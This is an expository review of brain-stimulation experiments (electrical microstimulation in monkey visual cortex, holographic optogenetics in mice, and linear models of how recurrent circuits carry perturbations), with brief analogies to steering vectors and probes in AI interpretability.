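People can describe what stimulation does to their experience. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) reports that stimulating the primary visual cortex reliably makes people see a phosphene, a small spot of light. The phosphene appears in the part of the visual field that the stimulated patch of cortex represents, and it moves when they move their eyes. Electrodes on the brain's surface produce phosphenes with 1 to 5 milliamperes, while electrodes inserted into the cortex need 10 to 100 times less current.

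Stimulating higher visual areas has less predictable effects. One patient saw a blue-purple colour when researchers stimulated a site that they later found responded most strongly to blue-purple images. In a study of face-selective sites, stimulation caused face-related hallucinations or briefly stopped patients from naming familiar faces at two thirds of the sites. In another study, stimulating a face-selective area produced either nothing or a simple phosphene. Monkeys seem to need extensive training before they can detect stimulation of higher visual areas.

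Cicmil and Krug suggest that these areas may rely on activity patterns too complex for a single electrode to induce. Experimenters can get around this by showing the animal an image during stimulation, so that the image produces most of the pattern and the current only has to bias the animal's judgement.

### Biasing a judgement of motion

Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990), in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, used this approach in MT. Monkeys watched a patch of dots, some moving together in one direction and the rest jumping about at random. The percentage moving together is called the coherence. At 100% the direction is obvious, and at 0% there is no correct answer.

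Each experiment had four steps:

1. Lower an electrode into MT until it reaches a cluster of neurons with the same preferred direction.
2. Place the dots in the part of the visual field to which those neurons respond, and make them move in either the preferred direction or the opposite one.
3. On a random half of the trials, pass pulses of 10 microamperes through the electrode, 200 times a second, while the monkey watches the dots.
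4. Remove the dots and let the monkey report their direction by looking at one of two targets. Reward it if it chose the dots' true direction.

The monkeys reported motion in the neurons' preferred direction more often when the current was on, although this earned them no extra reward. *Microstimulation in visual area MT* (Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues, 1992) later reported on 139 such experiments. Stimulation had a statistically significant effect in 89 of them (64%), and in 86 of those it shifted choices towards the preferred direction. If the neurons' tuning had been irrelevant, about half of these effects should have gone the other way.

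Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) considered the stimulation result alongside two others. Chemical lesions of MT impaired monkeys' performance on the task, and MT neurons were sensitive enough to the dots to account for how well the monkeys judged them. The three results make a stronger case together than any one does alone, because recordings can't establish a causal role, and stimulation might have influenced the decision through neurons that don't normally contribute to it.

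### Stimulation as an amount of motion

Researchers can express the effect of the current as an equivalent change in the dots. They fit the monkey's choices with the same kind of curve that Katz and colleagues used, plus a term for the current:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁C + b₂S))),

where P is the probability of choosing the neurons' preferred direction. C is the coherence in per cent, with a minus sign when the dots move in the opposite direction, and S is 1 on trials with stimulation and 0 on the others. The coefficient b₀ captures any bias the monkey has without stimulation, b₁ its sensitivity to motion, and b₂ the effect of the current.

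Adding b₂ has the same effect as raising the coherence by b₂/b₁, because

b₁(C + b₂/b₁) = b₁C + b₂.

The ratio b₂/b₁ is therefore the equivalent stimulus. For example, if b₀ = 0, b₁ = 0.1 per percentage point of coherence, and b₂ = 1, the current is equivalent to 1/0.1 = 10% coherence. At zero coherence, it raises the share of the monkey's choices in the preferred direction from 50% to 73%.

| Coherence | Preferred choices without current | Preferred choices with current | Increase in percentage points |
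|---|---|---|---|
| −20% | 12% | 27% | 15 |
| −10% | 27% | 50% | 23 |
| 0% | 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 10% | 73% | 88% | 15 |
| 20% | 88% | 95% | 7 |

In every row, the current has the same effect as adding 10% coherence, but it changes fewer choices when the dots already move strongly in the preferred direction. Its effect can therefore look negligible in a test with very clear motion. At −10% coherence, the current cancels the effect of the dots, and the monkey chooses at random.

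The formula assumes that stimulation moves the curve sideways without changing its slope. If the current had only scrambled the motion signal, the curve would have become flatter, without a consistent shift towards the preferred direction. At one site that DeAngelis and Newsome stimulated, the shift was equivalent to 38.7% coherence, and the slope didn't change significantly. That shift was larger than the monkey's average threshold of 21.5%, the coherence it needed to reach a set level of accuracy.

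### A change in evidence or a push towards a target

Response times suggest that the current affected the monkey's judgement of the dots, rather than only making it look towards one target. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) let monkeys answer whenever they were ready. Stimulating MT sped up choices of the stimulated neurons' preferred direction and slowed down choices of the opposite one. Stimulation therefore had an effect even when the monkey chose the opposite direction, as one would expect if it added to the evidence for the preferred one.

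The effect of stimulation also depends on where the dots are. In some experiments in *Linking neural population formatting to function* (Ruff, Markman and colleagues, 2025), the stimulated MT neurons responded to the part of the visual field that contained the choice targets instead of the dots. Stimulation then did not systematically bias choices. If the current had been driving eye movements directly, it should have biased choices in these experiments too.

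Experimenters have also tested whether stimulation changes a monkey's confidence, by sometimes offering a smaller but certain reward instead of the gamble on its answer. Monkeys tend to take this safe option when the motion is weak. If the current again has the same effect as 10% coherence, a monkey should be least confident when the dots move at 10% coherence in the opposite direction, because the two cancel. At zero coherence, it should be more confident than it would be without the current. The monkeys' use of the safe option shifted as if the motion of the dots had changed. If the current had merely confused them, they would have taken the safe option more often at every coherence.

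So monkeys behave in several respects as though the current had added motion to the dots. This doesn't show that they see the added motion, because a monkey can't describe what it sees, and a signal in MT might influence its decision without changing its conscious experience.

Stimulating a brain area can also affect an animal's choices even if the animal can largely do without that area. In experiments by Hanks (2006), stimulating LIP influenced monkeys' decisions about moving dots and how long they took to decide. Yet Katz and colleagues found that silencing LIP barely impaired such decisions. Both results can be true if other neurons normally supply enough evidence for the decision but LIP's output still has some influence on it. That influence may be enough for someone who only wants to change a system's output, but it would be less useful for finding where the system makes its decisions.

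### Sites where stimulation does nothing

More than a third of the 139 experiments showed no significant effect, although the experimenters had chosen the sites for their tuning to direction. DeAngelis and Newsome found a likely reason, which is that most MT neurons are also tuned to binocular disparity, the slight difference between the two eyes' images that indicates depth.

Although the monkeys only had to judge direction, the effect of stimulation in two of the three depended on a site's disparity tuning. Stimulation almost always biased their choices at sites with weak disparity tuning, and much less often at sites with strong disparity tuning. The correlation between the strength of a site's disparity tuning and the effect of stimulation was −0.69 in one of these monkeys and −0.52 in the other. In the third monkey it was −0.025, and stimulation often biased choices at strongly disparity-tuned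 sites too.

Disparity tuning and direction tuning were not significantly correlated in 571 separate recordings, so a decoder could probably have read direction even at the sites where stimulation was ineffective. Stimulation therefore probably didn't fail there because disparity-tuned neurons carry less information about direction. DeAngelis and Newsome propose instead that the first two monkeys based their decisions mainly on neurons without disparity tuning, while the third also used neurons with it. The third monkey had the lowest average threshold (16.1%, against 21.5% and 22.8%), which would make sense if it drew on more neurons, but three animals are too few to establish the link.

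One of the first two monkeys also learned to judge depth. In that task, stimulation had little or no effect at sites weakly tuned to disparity and larger effects at strongly tuned ones. Whether a site could influence the monkey's behaviour therefore depended on the task. Similarly, a steering direction that fails on one task in an AI system might still work on another.

### Larger rewards weaken the effect

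The effect of stimulation also varies from trial to trial at a single site. Cicmil, Cumming and colleagues (2015), in *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions*, showed two monkeys a transparent rotating cylinder made of dots. The dots on its front and back surfaces move in opposite directions, so the viewer needs depth cues to tell which way the cylinder turns. As *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* explains, stimulation should systematically affect the reported rotation only if the brain uses MT neurons' combined tuning to direction and depth. At 28 of 48 sites, stimulation did significantly bias the monkeys towards the rotation the neurons preferred.

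Correct answers raised the reward available on later trials, up to twice the average of the smaller rewards. Cicmil and colleagues measured the shift in the monkeys' choices relative to their discrimination threshold. At the 28 effective sites, the median shift was 0.88 when the available reward was small and 0.67 when it was large.

They explain this with a model in which the brain adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a bound, and then chooses. In simplified form, the probability of choosing the neurons' preferred rotation is

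P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2B(kC + m))).

Here C is the strength of the depth cue, k is the monkey's sensitivity to it, m is the evidence added by the current, and B is the distance from the starting point to the bound. The equivalent stimulus is m/k. Raising B makes choices more accurate but leaves m/k unchanged, because B multiplies the evidence from the current and the image equally. Raising k also makes choices more accurate but reduces m/k. In the earlier dots example, if b₁ rose from 0.1 to 0.125 while b₂ stayed at 1, the current would be equivalent to 8% coherence instead of 10%.

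In Cicmil and colleagues' fitted model, k was 38% higher with large rewards in one monkey and 80% higher in the other, while B was 21% and 38% lower. On this account, larger rewards made the monkeys more sensitive to the image but not to the current, so the current had less effect on their choices.

Another possibility is that the monkeys noticed the stimulation and corrected for it more carefully when more juice was at stake. To test this, the researchers replaced the current with an extra depth signal in the image and marked the altered trials by changing the dots from black to white. They trained one monkey on this task, rewarding it only for answers that would have been correct without the extra signal. Even after 45,000 training trials, the monkey's choices still shifted with the signal, and the shift was no smaller when the reward was large. If the monkey didn't correct for a signal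 that obvious, it probably didn't correct for the current either, though the control involved only one animal.

The effect remained when the researchers looked separately at periods of good and poor performance. This matters because reward size also depended on recent performance, so the monkey might simply have been more attentive on trials with large rewards.

### Averaging in one area and a winner in another

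Ruff and colleagues let two monkeys report any direction of motion by looking at a point on a ring, because a choice between two targets doesn't show how the brain combines the current with the image. Coloured parts of the ring raised or lowered the reward, so the monkeys had to weigh the motion against the reward each answer might bring.

The researchers recorded from MT and from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain linked to decisions and expected reward. They could decode both motion and reward from both areas, but the directions along which these two variables varied in the space of neural states overlapped less in MT than in the prefrontal cortex.

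Suppose a population represents motion along (1, 0) and reward along (0, 1). Stimulation that shifts activity by (1, 0) changes the motion readout by 1 and leaves the reward readout unchanged. If the population instead represents reward along (0.8, 0.6), the same stimulation changes the reward readout by 0.8. Stimulation meant to change the apparent motion would then also change how rewarding a choice looks.

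To predict what stimulation would do, Ruff and colleagues built an artificial recurrent network with two modules. They trained the first to report motion and reward separately, as MT seemed to, and the second to combine them into an expected reward for every possible choice. When they activated units in the first module, the network chose a direction between the dots' direction and the units' preferred direction. When they activated units in the second module, the network chose one of those two directions and almost never one in between.

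The monkeys showed the same difference when the researchers stimulated 50 sites in MT and 33 in the prefrontal cortex. Suppose the dots move at 100 degrees to a site's preferred direction, and the current and the dots have equal influence. The monkey's choices cluster around 50 degrees if MT averages the two signals, but half are near 0 degrees and half near 100 if the prefrontal cortex follows only one of them on each trial. The mean is 50 degrees in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at average choices would miss the difference.

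As the network had predicted, stimulating the prefrontal cortex also had a much greater effect when the site's preferred direction had the highest reward. In MT, reward made little difference to the effect of stimulation. In the cylinder task, Cicmil and colleagues varied the reward for any correct answer, while this experiment offered larger rewards for particular directions, so the results need not conflict.

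Ruff and colleagues tested whether the two areas differed only because the current was stronger, relative to the dots, in one of them. When they weakened the motion, the current had more influence in both areas, but stimulating MT still produced an average of the two directions, and stimulating the prefrontal cortex still produced a choice of one or the other. MT stimulation doesn't lead to averaging in every task, however. When rewards no longer depended on direction, it occasionally led to a choice of one direction if the dots moved at more than 150 degrees to the stimulated neurons' preferred direction.

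The experiment supports the idea that the arrangement of information in a population affects what a perturbation does. It doesn't isolate that arrangement as the cause, because the two brain areas also differ in their connections and their place in the decision process, and the network's two modules had different functions. Even so, researchers perturbed an artificial recurrent network and used the results to correctly predict how perturbing a brain would change behaviour. However, they had designed that network to resemble the two brain areas, and language models don't resemble those areas.

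### Using a model to choose what to stimulate

MT suits microstimulation because its columns correspond to a simple variable. The inferotemporal cortex, which supports object recognition, is harder to work with. *Relationship Between the Activities of Gloss-Selective Neurons in the Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* reports that the sites where neurons responded selectively to gloss didn't precisely match the sites where stimulation changed a monkey's judgements of gloss. One suggested reason is that the monkey used another cue, such as brightness or contrast.

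Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, 2026) therefore used artificial networks to choose which sites in the inferotemporal cortex to stimulate and which images to show. They arranged each network's units on a simulated sheet of cortex and trained nearby units to respond similarly. The resulting clusters of units with related functions allowed a simulated current to have a local effect.

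The procedure had five steps:

1. Record a monkey's neural responses to 4,000 computer-generated images, and select the network and electrode array that match best.
2. Place a simulated electrode array on the network's sheet, in the position where its responses best match those of the monkey's array.
3. For each candidate site, generate sequences of seven images that should gradually raise or lower activity at that site while leaving activity at the other recorded sites unchanged.
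4. Simulate stimulation in the network, and pick the combinations of site and images with the largest predicted effect on choices.
5. Test those combinations in the monkey.

In the fourth step, the simulated current changes the activity of a unit at distance d from the electrode by

Δr(d) = min(r_base + γf, r_max) × exp(−d/λ).

Here f is the number of pulses per second, γ sets how much each pulse contributes, and λ sets how far the effect spreads and increases with the current. The researchers used a baseline r_base of 30 spikes per second and a ceiling r_max of 200. For example, with 300 pulses per second and γ = 0.5, the change is 180 spikes per second at the electrode, 66 at a distance of λ, and 24 at twice that distance. The formula applies the same change to every unit at the same distance, whereas Histed and colleagues saw a few scattered ones respond. It may still describe the average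 activity reasonably well.

On each trial, the monkey saw one image from a sequence of seven for 200 milliseconds and then chose which of the sequence's two end images it resembled more. On half the trials, the researchers stimulated the chosen site at 50 microamperes for 200 milliseconds. They measured the effect as the change in the area under the curve relating the monkey's choices to the images.

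| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 2 | 1 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual effects | 0.58 and 0.53 | Not significant |
| Average shift in the predicted direction | Not significant | Significant (p = 0.043) |

In the first experiment, the model's predictions accounted for about 34% and 28% of the variation in the effects. The estimates are imprecise because there were few sites. The 95% confidence interval for the first monkey's correlation, for example, ran from 0.20 to 0.89.

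A model can correctly rank sites by the effect of stimulating them and still be wrong about the size of every effect. If it predicted shifts of 10, 20 and 30 and the monkey's actual shifts were −5, 0 and 5, the correlation would be perfect but the actual average shift would be zero. Mehrer and colleagues report that their model tended to overestimate the effects. In the first experiment, the model selected combinations with strong predicted effects, but the actual average shift wasn't significantly greater than zero.

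The second experiment, which used nine sites, did produce a significant average shift, but the model could no longer predict which sites would have larger effects. In the preprint version, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) report a correlation of only 0.09. They blame the deteriorating signal from the implants, which also prevented them from repeating the experiment in the second monkey. That explanation is plausible, but one would also expect this result if the first correlation had been partly luck.

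The researchers also converted the network's activity into pictures to show how the simulated current might affect perception. Stimulating a face-selective site in the network added a second face to a picture of a cat. Similarly, an epilepsy patient reported seeing faces superimposed on whatever he was looking at when doctors stimulated a face-selective part of his brain. However, the simulated current was 1,000 microamperes, 20 times what the monkeys received, and the pictures show a change in the network's activity rather than what a monkey saw.

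Mehrer and colleagues didn't compare the sites and images selected using the model with randomly selected ones, so it's unclear how much the model helped. They couldn't run that comparison afterwards because the implants' signals had become too poor and the implants had been removed from both monkeys.

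## Optogenetic stimulation of chosen neurons

Microstimulation depends on neighbouring neurons having similar tuning, as they do in MT. In mouse primary visual cortex (V1), neurons that prefer vertical edges sit among neurons that prefer horizontal ones, so a current would activate a mixture. To activate only those that prefer vertical edges, experimenters have to target each cell separately. They can now do this with the all-optical method, which uses light both to record activity and to change it.

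### How to aim at single neurons

An experiment usually has six steps:

1. Insert two genes into the neurons, one for the glowing indicator used in calcium imaging and one for an opsin, the light-sensitive protein used in optogenetics.
2. Film the neurons while the animal sees images, hears tones or performs a task, and work out what each neuron responds to.
3. Choose a group of neurons to stimulate, called an ensemble.
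4. Calculate a hologram that splits a laser beam into one spot of light for each chosen neuron.
5. Switch on the laser, typically in pulses of 10 to 100 milliseconds.
6. Film the response of the chosen neurons and the neurons around them, and measure what the animal does.

Ordinary optogenetics lights a whole area and activates every neuron there that has the opsin. The all-optical method uses two-photon excitation, in which an opsin molecule must absorb two low-energy photons almost at once. The chance of this rises with the square of the light's intensity. Where the beam is ten times as wide as at its focus, its intensity is 100 times lower, and each molecule is 10,000 times less likely to respond. Papaioannou and Medini (2022), in *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits*, add that the longer wavelengths also scatter less and so reach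 deeper into the brain.

A spatial light modulator makes the hologram by delaying the light by different amounts at different points across the beam. When a lens focuses the beam, the light waves reinforce one another at the chosen spots and largely cancel elsewhere. In the most widely used version, according to *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation and its potential application*, each spot then traces a small spiral that covers the neuron's cell body.

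A laser spot aimed at one neuron can also activate a neighbour, which in V1 may well prefer a different orientation. In *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues (2026) tested how far they could move a spot away from a neuron before its response fell by half. The distance was about 12 to 19 micrometres sideways and 18 to 38 micrometres in depth, depending on the laser power and the opsin. Cell bodies are roughly 15 micrometres across, so a neighbour can be within that range.

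### Triggering a learned response with no image

In *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019) stimulated neurons in V1 of mice that had learned to lick after one visual stimulus (Go) and hold back after another (No-Go). Reactivating the ensemble that responded to a stimulus improved the mice's performance, and disrupting such an ensemble made it worse. Activating just two neurons could make the mice lick without any visual stimulus.

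Two neurons can have such an effect if they activate others. Suppose that ten neurons all excite one another, and each fires when at least two of the others do. Activating any two of them then activates the other eight. Neuroscientists call this pattern completion. The experimenter changes two entries of the neural state, and the recurrent connections change the other eight.

Carrillo-Reid and colleagues deliberately looked for neurons that could trigger a lick, so their result doesn't mean that any two neurons in V1 can do so. *Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior* describes the statistical model they used. It is a graph whose nodes are neurons, with links between neurons whose activity depended on each other. Other groups have chosen neurons by their average activity during the task, and stimulated 10 to 30 at once.

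V1 also seems to use pattern completion to represent illusory contours, which are edges that an image only implies. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* describes recording several thousand V1 neurons, identifying the ones that responded to illusory contours, and stimulating them in the same session. The paper reports that these neurons drive pattern completion within V1.

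Marshel and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical layer-specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, tested whether stimulation could substitute for showing a particular image. Their mice had to discriminate between orientations, and the researchers stimulated V1 neurons in layer 2/3, near the surface of the cortex, and in the deeper layer 5. Stimulating either layer could elicit the discrimination behaviour, but layer 5 required fewer neurons. Activity spread more from layer 2/3 to layer 5 than in the other direction. The activity that followed stimulation resembled the response to real images and correctly predicted what the mice did.

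### Detecting stimulation without knowing its content

A mouse that licks in response to stimulation may have experienced something like the image, or may only have noticed something unusual. Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, studied only the ability to notice stimulation. They trained mice to lick for sugar water whenever they detected activation of the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers.

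The researchers first trained the mice with bright light over the whole area and gradually dimmed it. They then switched to holographic stimulation aimed at 200 neurons. By the end of this stage, the mice licked on 88% of trials with holographic stimulation and 11% without any. In the final test, the researchers varied the number of targets from 200 down to 5.

Dalgleish and colleagues were filming the neurons, so they could count how many of the targets responded. On average, 46% did. The mice could detect about 14 activated neurons, and their performance levelled off at about 37. At the average success rate, this corresponds to targeting about 30 and 80 neurons. If the stimulation also activated neighbouring neurons, more neurons were active than these counts include.

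The threshold fell as the mice learned, so 14 neurons isn't a fixed limit of the barrel cortex. Mice with more practice might need fewer.

Dalgleish and colleagues chose neurons by how much opsin they contained, regardless of which touches the neurons responded to, and did not try to target the same neurons every day. The ensembles therefore had no particular meaning for the mice to recognise, and the mice only had to notice unexpected activity. This makes the experiment a good test of sensitivity, but it doesn't show that 14 neurons are enough to produce the experience of a specific touch.

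The discrimination task used by Marshel and colleagues is a stronger test than simple detection, because a mouse that noticed only that something had happened would respond the same way to both orientations. Even so, a mouse could learn to tell two artificial sensations apart without either of them looking like an edge. The evidence would be more convincing if a mouse trained only on images responded correctly the first time experimenters replaced the image with stimulation, because it would have had no chance to learn what the stimulation meant. A later section describes a similar ambiguity in experiments where researchers insert a concept into an AI model's activity and ask the model to report it.

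### Decoding an image that was never shown

Researchers can also compare the activity that stimulation produces with the activity that images produce. Abdeladim and colleagues did so with a microscope that can film an area of mouse cortex up to 5 millimetres wide, enough to cover many visual areas at once. They first showed mice stripes in four orientations and trained a decoder to identify the orientation from the neural responses. Then, with no image on the screen, they stimulated groups of V1 neurons that shared a preferred orientation and used the decoder to classify the resulting activity.

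In a second experiment, the researchers stimulated neurons in the lateromedial area (LM), another visual area, and trained decoders on the stimulated activity itself to identify which of two patterns had been imposed.

| Training data | Neurons the decoder read | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to images | All recorded neurons | 31.6% | 25% |
| Responses to images | Higher visual areas, without V1 | 27.1% | 25% |
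| Responses to stimulation of LM | All recorded neurons | 88% | 50% |
| Responses to stimulation of LM | All except the targets | 73% | 50% |
| Responses to stimulation of LM | Areas other than LM | 65% | 50% |

The first row includes V1, which contains the neurons the researchers stimulated directly. The second row is better evidence that the signal spread, because it uses only areas that V1 had to influence through its connections. The effect there was statistically significant (p = 0.04) but tiny, with about two more correct answers per 100 trials than guessing.

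The decoder trained on stimulation can use any consistent difference between the two patterns, whether or not it resembles activity evoked by something the mouse would see. The decoder trained on images succeeds only if the imposed activity resembles natural activity in the directions it reads. Stimulating a small ensemble can therefore produce activity in distant areas that is distinctive but only faintly resembles the response to an image.

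The low accuracy may partly be due to how the responses were measured. Stimulation light interfered with the filming, so the researchers could analyse only the last part of each response, as it faded. One example ensemble also contained only ten neurons, while an image would normally activate many more. The mice didn't report what they saw, so the result shows that some visual information reached other areas, but not that it produced a visual experience.

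### How the surrounding neurons compensate

Stimulating an ensemble often suppresses the neurons around it. Dalgleish and colleagues found that the more neurons they activated, the more they suppressed others nearby, so the overall balance between activation and suppression stayed about the same as during spontaneous activity. Abdeladim and colleagues also saw net suppression in the area they stimulated, but in more distant areas they saw net excitation among the neurons that responded reliably.

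Kang, Babola and Kanold (2025), in *Rapid rebalancing of co-tuned ensemble activity in the auditory cortex*, found that the compensation can be specific. They played tones of 16 and 54 kilohertz to mice while stimulating five neurons that preferred one of the two frequencies. About 72% of the targeted neurons responded more strongly than before. Other neurons that preferred the same frequency responded less strongly to it, even if they weren't close to the targets. Neurons that preferred the other frequency didn't show this effect.

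Neurons also respond less to repeated tones, which could be mistaken for suppression. Kang and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with the laser power set to zero. The responses of neurons with the same preference as the targets declined more with real stimulation than in this control. Total activity across all the sound-responsive neurons didn't differ significantly between conditions. The changes persisted into the next recording session, after the stimulation had stopped.

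When a network compensates for stimulation, some readouts may not change. Suppose stimulation raises the activity of five neurons by 1 each, and the network lowers the activity of 50 others with the same preference by 0.1 each. A readout that weights all 55 neurons equally doesn't change, since 5 × 1 − 50 × 0.1 = 0, but one that gives the five targets double weight rises by 5. Mice might therefore detect stimulation through neurons that have large weights in whatever circuit controls the lick. Learning could increase these weights and lower the threshold, although in Dalgleish and colleagues' experiment the targets changed from day to day, so learning would have had to work across different targets.

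Stimulating more neurons doesn't necessarily produce more of the same effect. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* reports that activating V1 neurons with a shared orientation preference could shift activity in the rest of the network either towards or away from that orientation, depending on the size of the ensemble. When Abdeladim and colleagues stimulated V1 and LM together, many neurons elsewhere changed less than the sum of the separate effects predicted, though they call this observation anecdotal because it comes from three sessions in two mice.

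### Stimulating the neurons with the largest decoder weights

In most of these experiments, researchers chose neurons by their responses or their opsin content. In the preprint *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions*, Rodrigues-Vaz, Athalye and colleagues (2025) instead chose them by their weights in a decoder, so the study directly tests whether a readout can guide an intervention.

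The experiment studied the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that many neuroscientists have thought invigorates movements and reinforces rewarded ones. Mice used one forelimb to push or pull a joystick that couldn't move. Both actions used the same four recorded muscles in slightly different proportions, so the experiment tested control over a small difference in muscle activity.

The procedure had four steps:

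1. Record the striatum during pushes and pulls, and fit a linear decoder that tells them apart. Neurons with positive weights indicate a push, and neurons with negative weights a pull.
2. Select equal numbers of neurons with the largest positive weights (the push ensemble) and the largest negative weights (the pull ensemble). Each ensemble had 4 to 11 neurons, with an average of 6.7.
3. Wait for the mouse to start a push or pull by itself. Once the force reaches 3 grams, stimulate one of the ensembles for 100 milliseconds, starting within about 2 milliseconds.
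4. Compare the force with matched trials without stimulation.

Stimulating the push ensemble during a push, or the pull ensemble during a pull, made the movement stronger. Stimulating the ensemble for the other action had no significant effect on force. The results come from 21 sessions in 10 mice.

The ensembles for the two actions served as controls for each other. If light, heat or general excitement had increased the force, stimulating either ensemble should have increased it during either action. Stimulating either D1 or D2 neurons increased the force when the ensemble matched the action, although the classical account says that D1 neurons promote movement and D2 neurons suppress it.

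Haufe and colleagues showed that decoder weights can be misleading, because a neuron may have a large weight only because it cancels another neuron's noise. Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues checked for this before stimulating, and found that their push ensemble was more active during pushes and their pull ensemble during pulls. Because the chosen neurons were also tuned to the movements, the study doesn't separate the value of decoder weights from that of ordinary tuning. That would require comparing neurons with large weights to equally tuned neurons with small weights.

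The decoder also doesn't fully explain force. Suppose force equalled the decoder's output, positive for a push and negative for a pull, and stimulating the push ensemble added 2. A push of 5 would rise to 7, as in the experiment. But a pull of −5 would weaken to −3, and the researchers found no significant weakening of pulls. Stimulation seems to have strengthened an action already under way without shifting it towards the opposite one.

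Stimulating neurons chosen with a decoder is close to using a probe's weights as a steering vector, except that the experimenters could only excite a few neurons, whereas a steering vector can raise some units and lower others. The result gives some support to the strong form of the stimulation premise, since the experimenters could use a decoder to identify which neurons would increase which force. But the stimulation worked only in the right state, so its effect didn't depend on the direction of the perturbation alone.

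### Timing stimulation to ongoing activity

The effects of stimulation can fade over trials or reverse depending on the animal's behavioural state, as Zhang, Dzialecka and colleagues (2025) point out in *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior*. The bias that Jeurissen and colleagues caused by silencing LIP also faded within a session.

The same stimulation can help or harm, depending on what the neurons are doing when it arrives. Suppose a mouse tends to choose correctly when a certain weighted sum of neural activity is near 10. Adding 4 helps when the sum is 6, but pushes it to 14 when it's already at 10. Experimenters who can read the sum just before stimulating can add activity only when it's needed.

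The system that Zhang and colleagues built does this in four steps:

1. Film the neurons about 30 times a second.
2. Estimate their activity from each frame, which takes about 14.5 milliseconds on average and so finishes before the next frame arrives.
3. Calculate a weighted sum and compare it with a threshold.
4. If the sum crosses the threshold, stimulate a chosen ensemble.

In a simple test, researchers used an opsin that silences neurons to suppress single V1 neurons' responses to stripes. When the system sent light only while a neuron was more active than usual, it averaged 4.2 pulses a second. A fixed rate of 6 pulses a second led to similar activity afterwards, although the researchers tried this on only four neurons in two mice.

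They then tried to correct decisions in seven mice. The mice touched smooth or rough sandpaper with their whiskers and, after a sound, licked one of two spouts to report the texture. About half a second before the sound, a linear decoder used activity in the barrel cortex to predict whether the mouse was about to make a mistake. On half of the trials where it predicted a mistake, the system activated neurons that preferred the texture the mouse was touching. On a third of the trials where it predicted a correct answer, the system activated neurons that preferred the other texture.

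Stimulation shifted the population's activity in different directions depending on its ongoing state, but it didn't change the mice's choices. Changing a decoder's output is therefore not enough to change behaviour, even with stimulation timed to individual trials.

The decoder may have been too inaccurate to pick the right trials. Zhang and colleagues say that signals about wrong decisions are sparse in the barrel cortex and hard to capture with a simple linear model. The mice's choices may also have depended little on the activity the decoder read, as Katz and colleagues found in LIP. Or the perturbation may have been too small, since the system could stimulate fewer than 50 neurons, within a single plane about 400 micrometres square. Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues stimulated even fewer, but in a different brain area and during an action that had already begun. They also triggered the laser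 from the force on the joystick, so the timing didn't depend on a decoder's prediction.

Systems that respond faster and reach more of the cortex could help to separate these explanations. Calcium indicators take tens of milliseconds to respond to a spike, and the stimulation laser obscures the neurons' glow while it's on. Zhang and colleagues suggest using indicators that respond directly to voltage, which could make the loop up to a hundred times faster. Abdeladim and colleagues can aim light anywhere within about 10 square millimetres of cortex, though not yet in response to the activity they record. Other groups have used holographic stimulation to test whether a population contains a line attractor, which would determine how long the effect of stimulation lasts.

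## How recurrent dynamics absorb or carry forward a perturbation

Stimulation changes neural activity while the light or current is on, but what happens afterwards depends on the circuit's connections. In monkey motor cortex, a very large change can disappear almost as soon as the light goes off, and the animal reaches as usual. Activating five neurons in the mouse hypothalamus, however, can leave activity raised for a minute or more. The linear model from the first section can produce both outcomes.

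### What becomes of a single push

In that model, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t). Suppose we run it twice with the same inputs, once from the state x and once from x + d. After one step the two states are Ax + Bu and Ax + Ad + Bu, so they differ by Ad. After k steps, they differ by

Aᵏd.

The inputs and the starting state cancel out, so how the perturbation evolves depends only on the connections and the direction of the push. Real circuits are nonlinear, so this holds only approximately and for small pushes, and the matrix A depends on the circuit's current state. That is one reason the same stimulation can have different effects at different times.

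In a two-unit example with a matrix A whose rows are (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), unit 1 keeps all of its activity and adds half of unit 2's, while unit 2 keeps half of its own.

| Push | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.875, 0.125) | (1, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.125, −0.125) | (0, 0) |

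The last two rows would mislead an experimenter who recorded only unit 1. Pushing unit 2 has no immediate effect on unit 1, but eventually changes it as much as pushing unit 1 directly does. The push (1, −1) raises unit 1 at once, but the effect then vanishes.

The sum of the two units' activities stays the same from one step to the next, because the new sum is (x₁ + 0.5x₂) + 0.5x₂ = x₁ + x₂. Unit 2's activity dies away, so the whole sum ends up in unit 1. A push (d₁, d₂) therefore leaves a lasting change of d₁ + d₂ in unit 1.

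This system stores a value along the direction (1, 0), since any lasting change ends up there. But a push of a given length produces the largest lasting change when it points along (1, 1). A push of length 1 along (1, 0) leaves a change of 1, while one of the same length along (1, 1), which is about (0.71, 0.71), leaves a change of 1.41. Neuroscientists call (1, 1) the selection vector because it determines how much of an input the system keeps.

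The difference can be much larger. If unit 1 received ten times unit 2's activity instead of half of it, pushing unit 2 by 1 would eventually raise unit 1 by 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20. Pushing unit 1 by 1 would still leave a change of 1.

In this example, a steering vector calculated as the difference between two average states would point along the storage direction, if the researcher measured the states after they had settled. Adding it would work, but less efficiently than pushing along the selection vector. To find the selection vector, the researcher needs to know how the state changes over time, or to try pushes in several directions and wait for the state to settle after each one.

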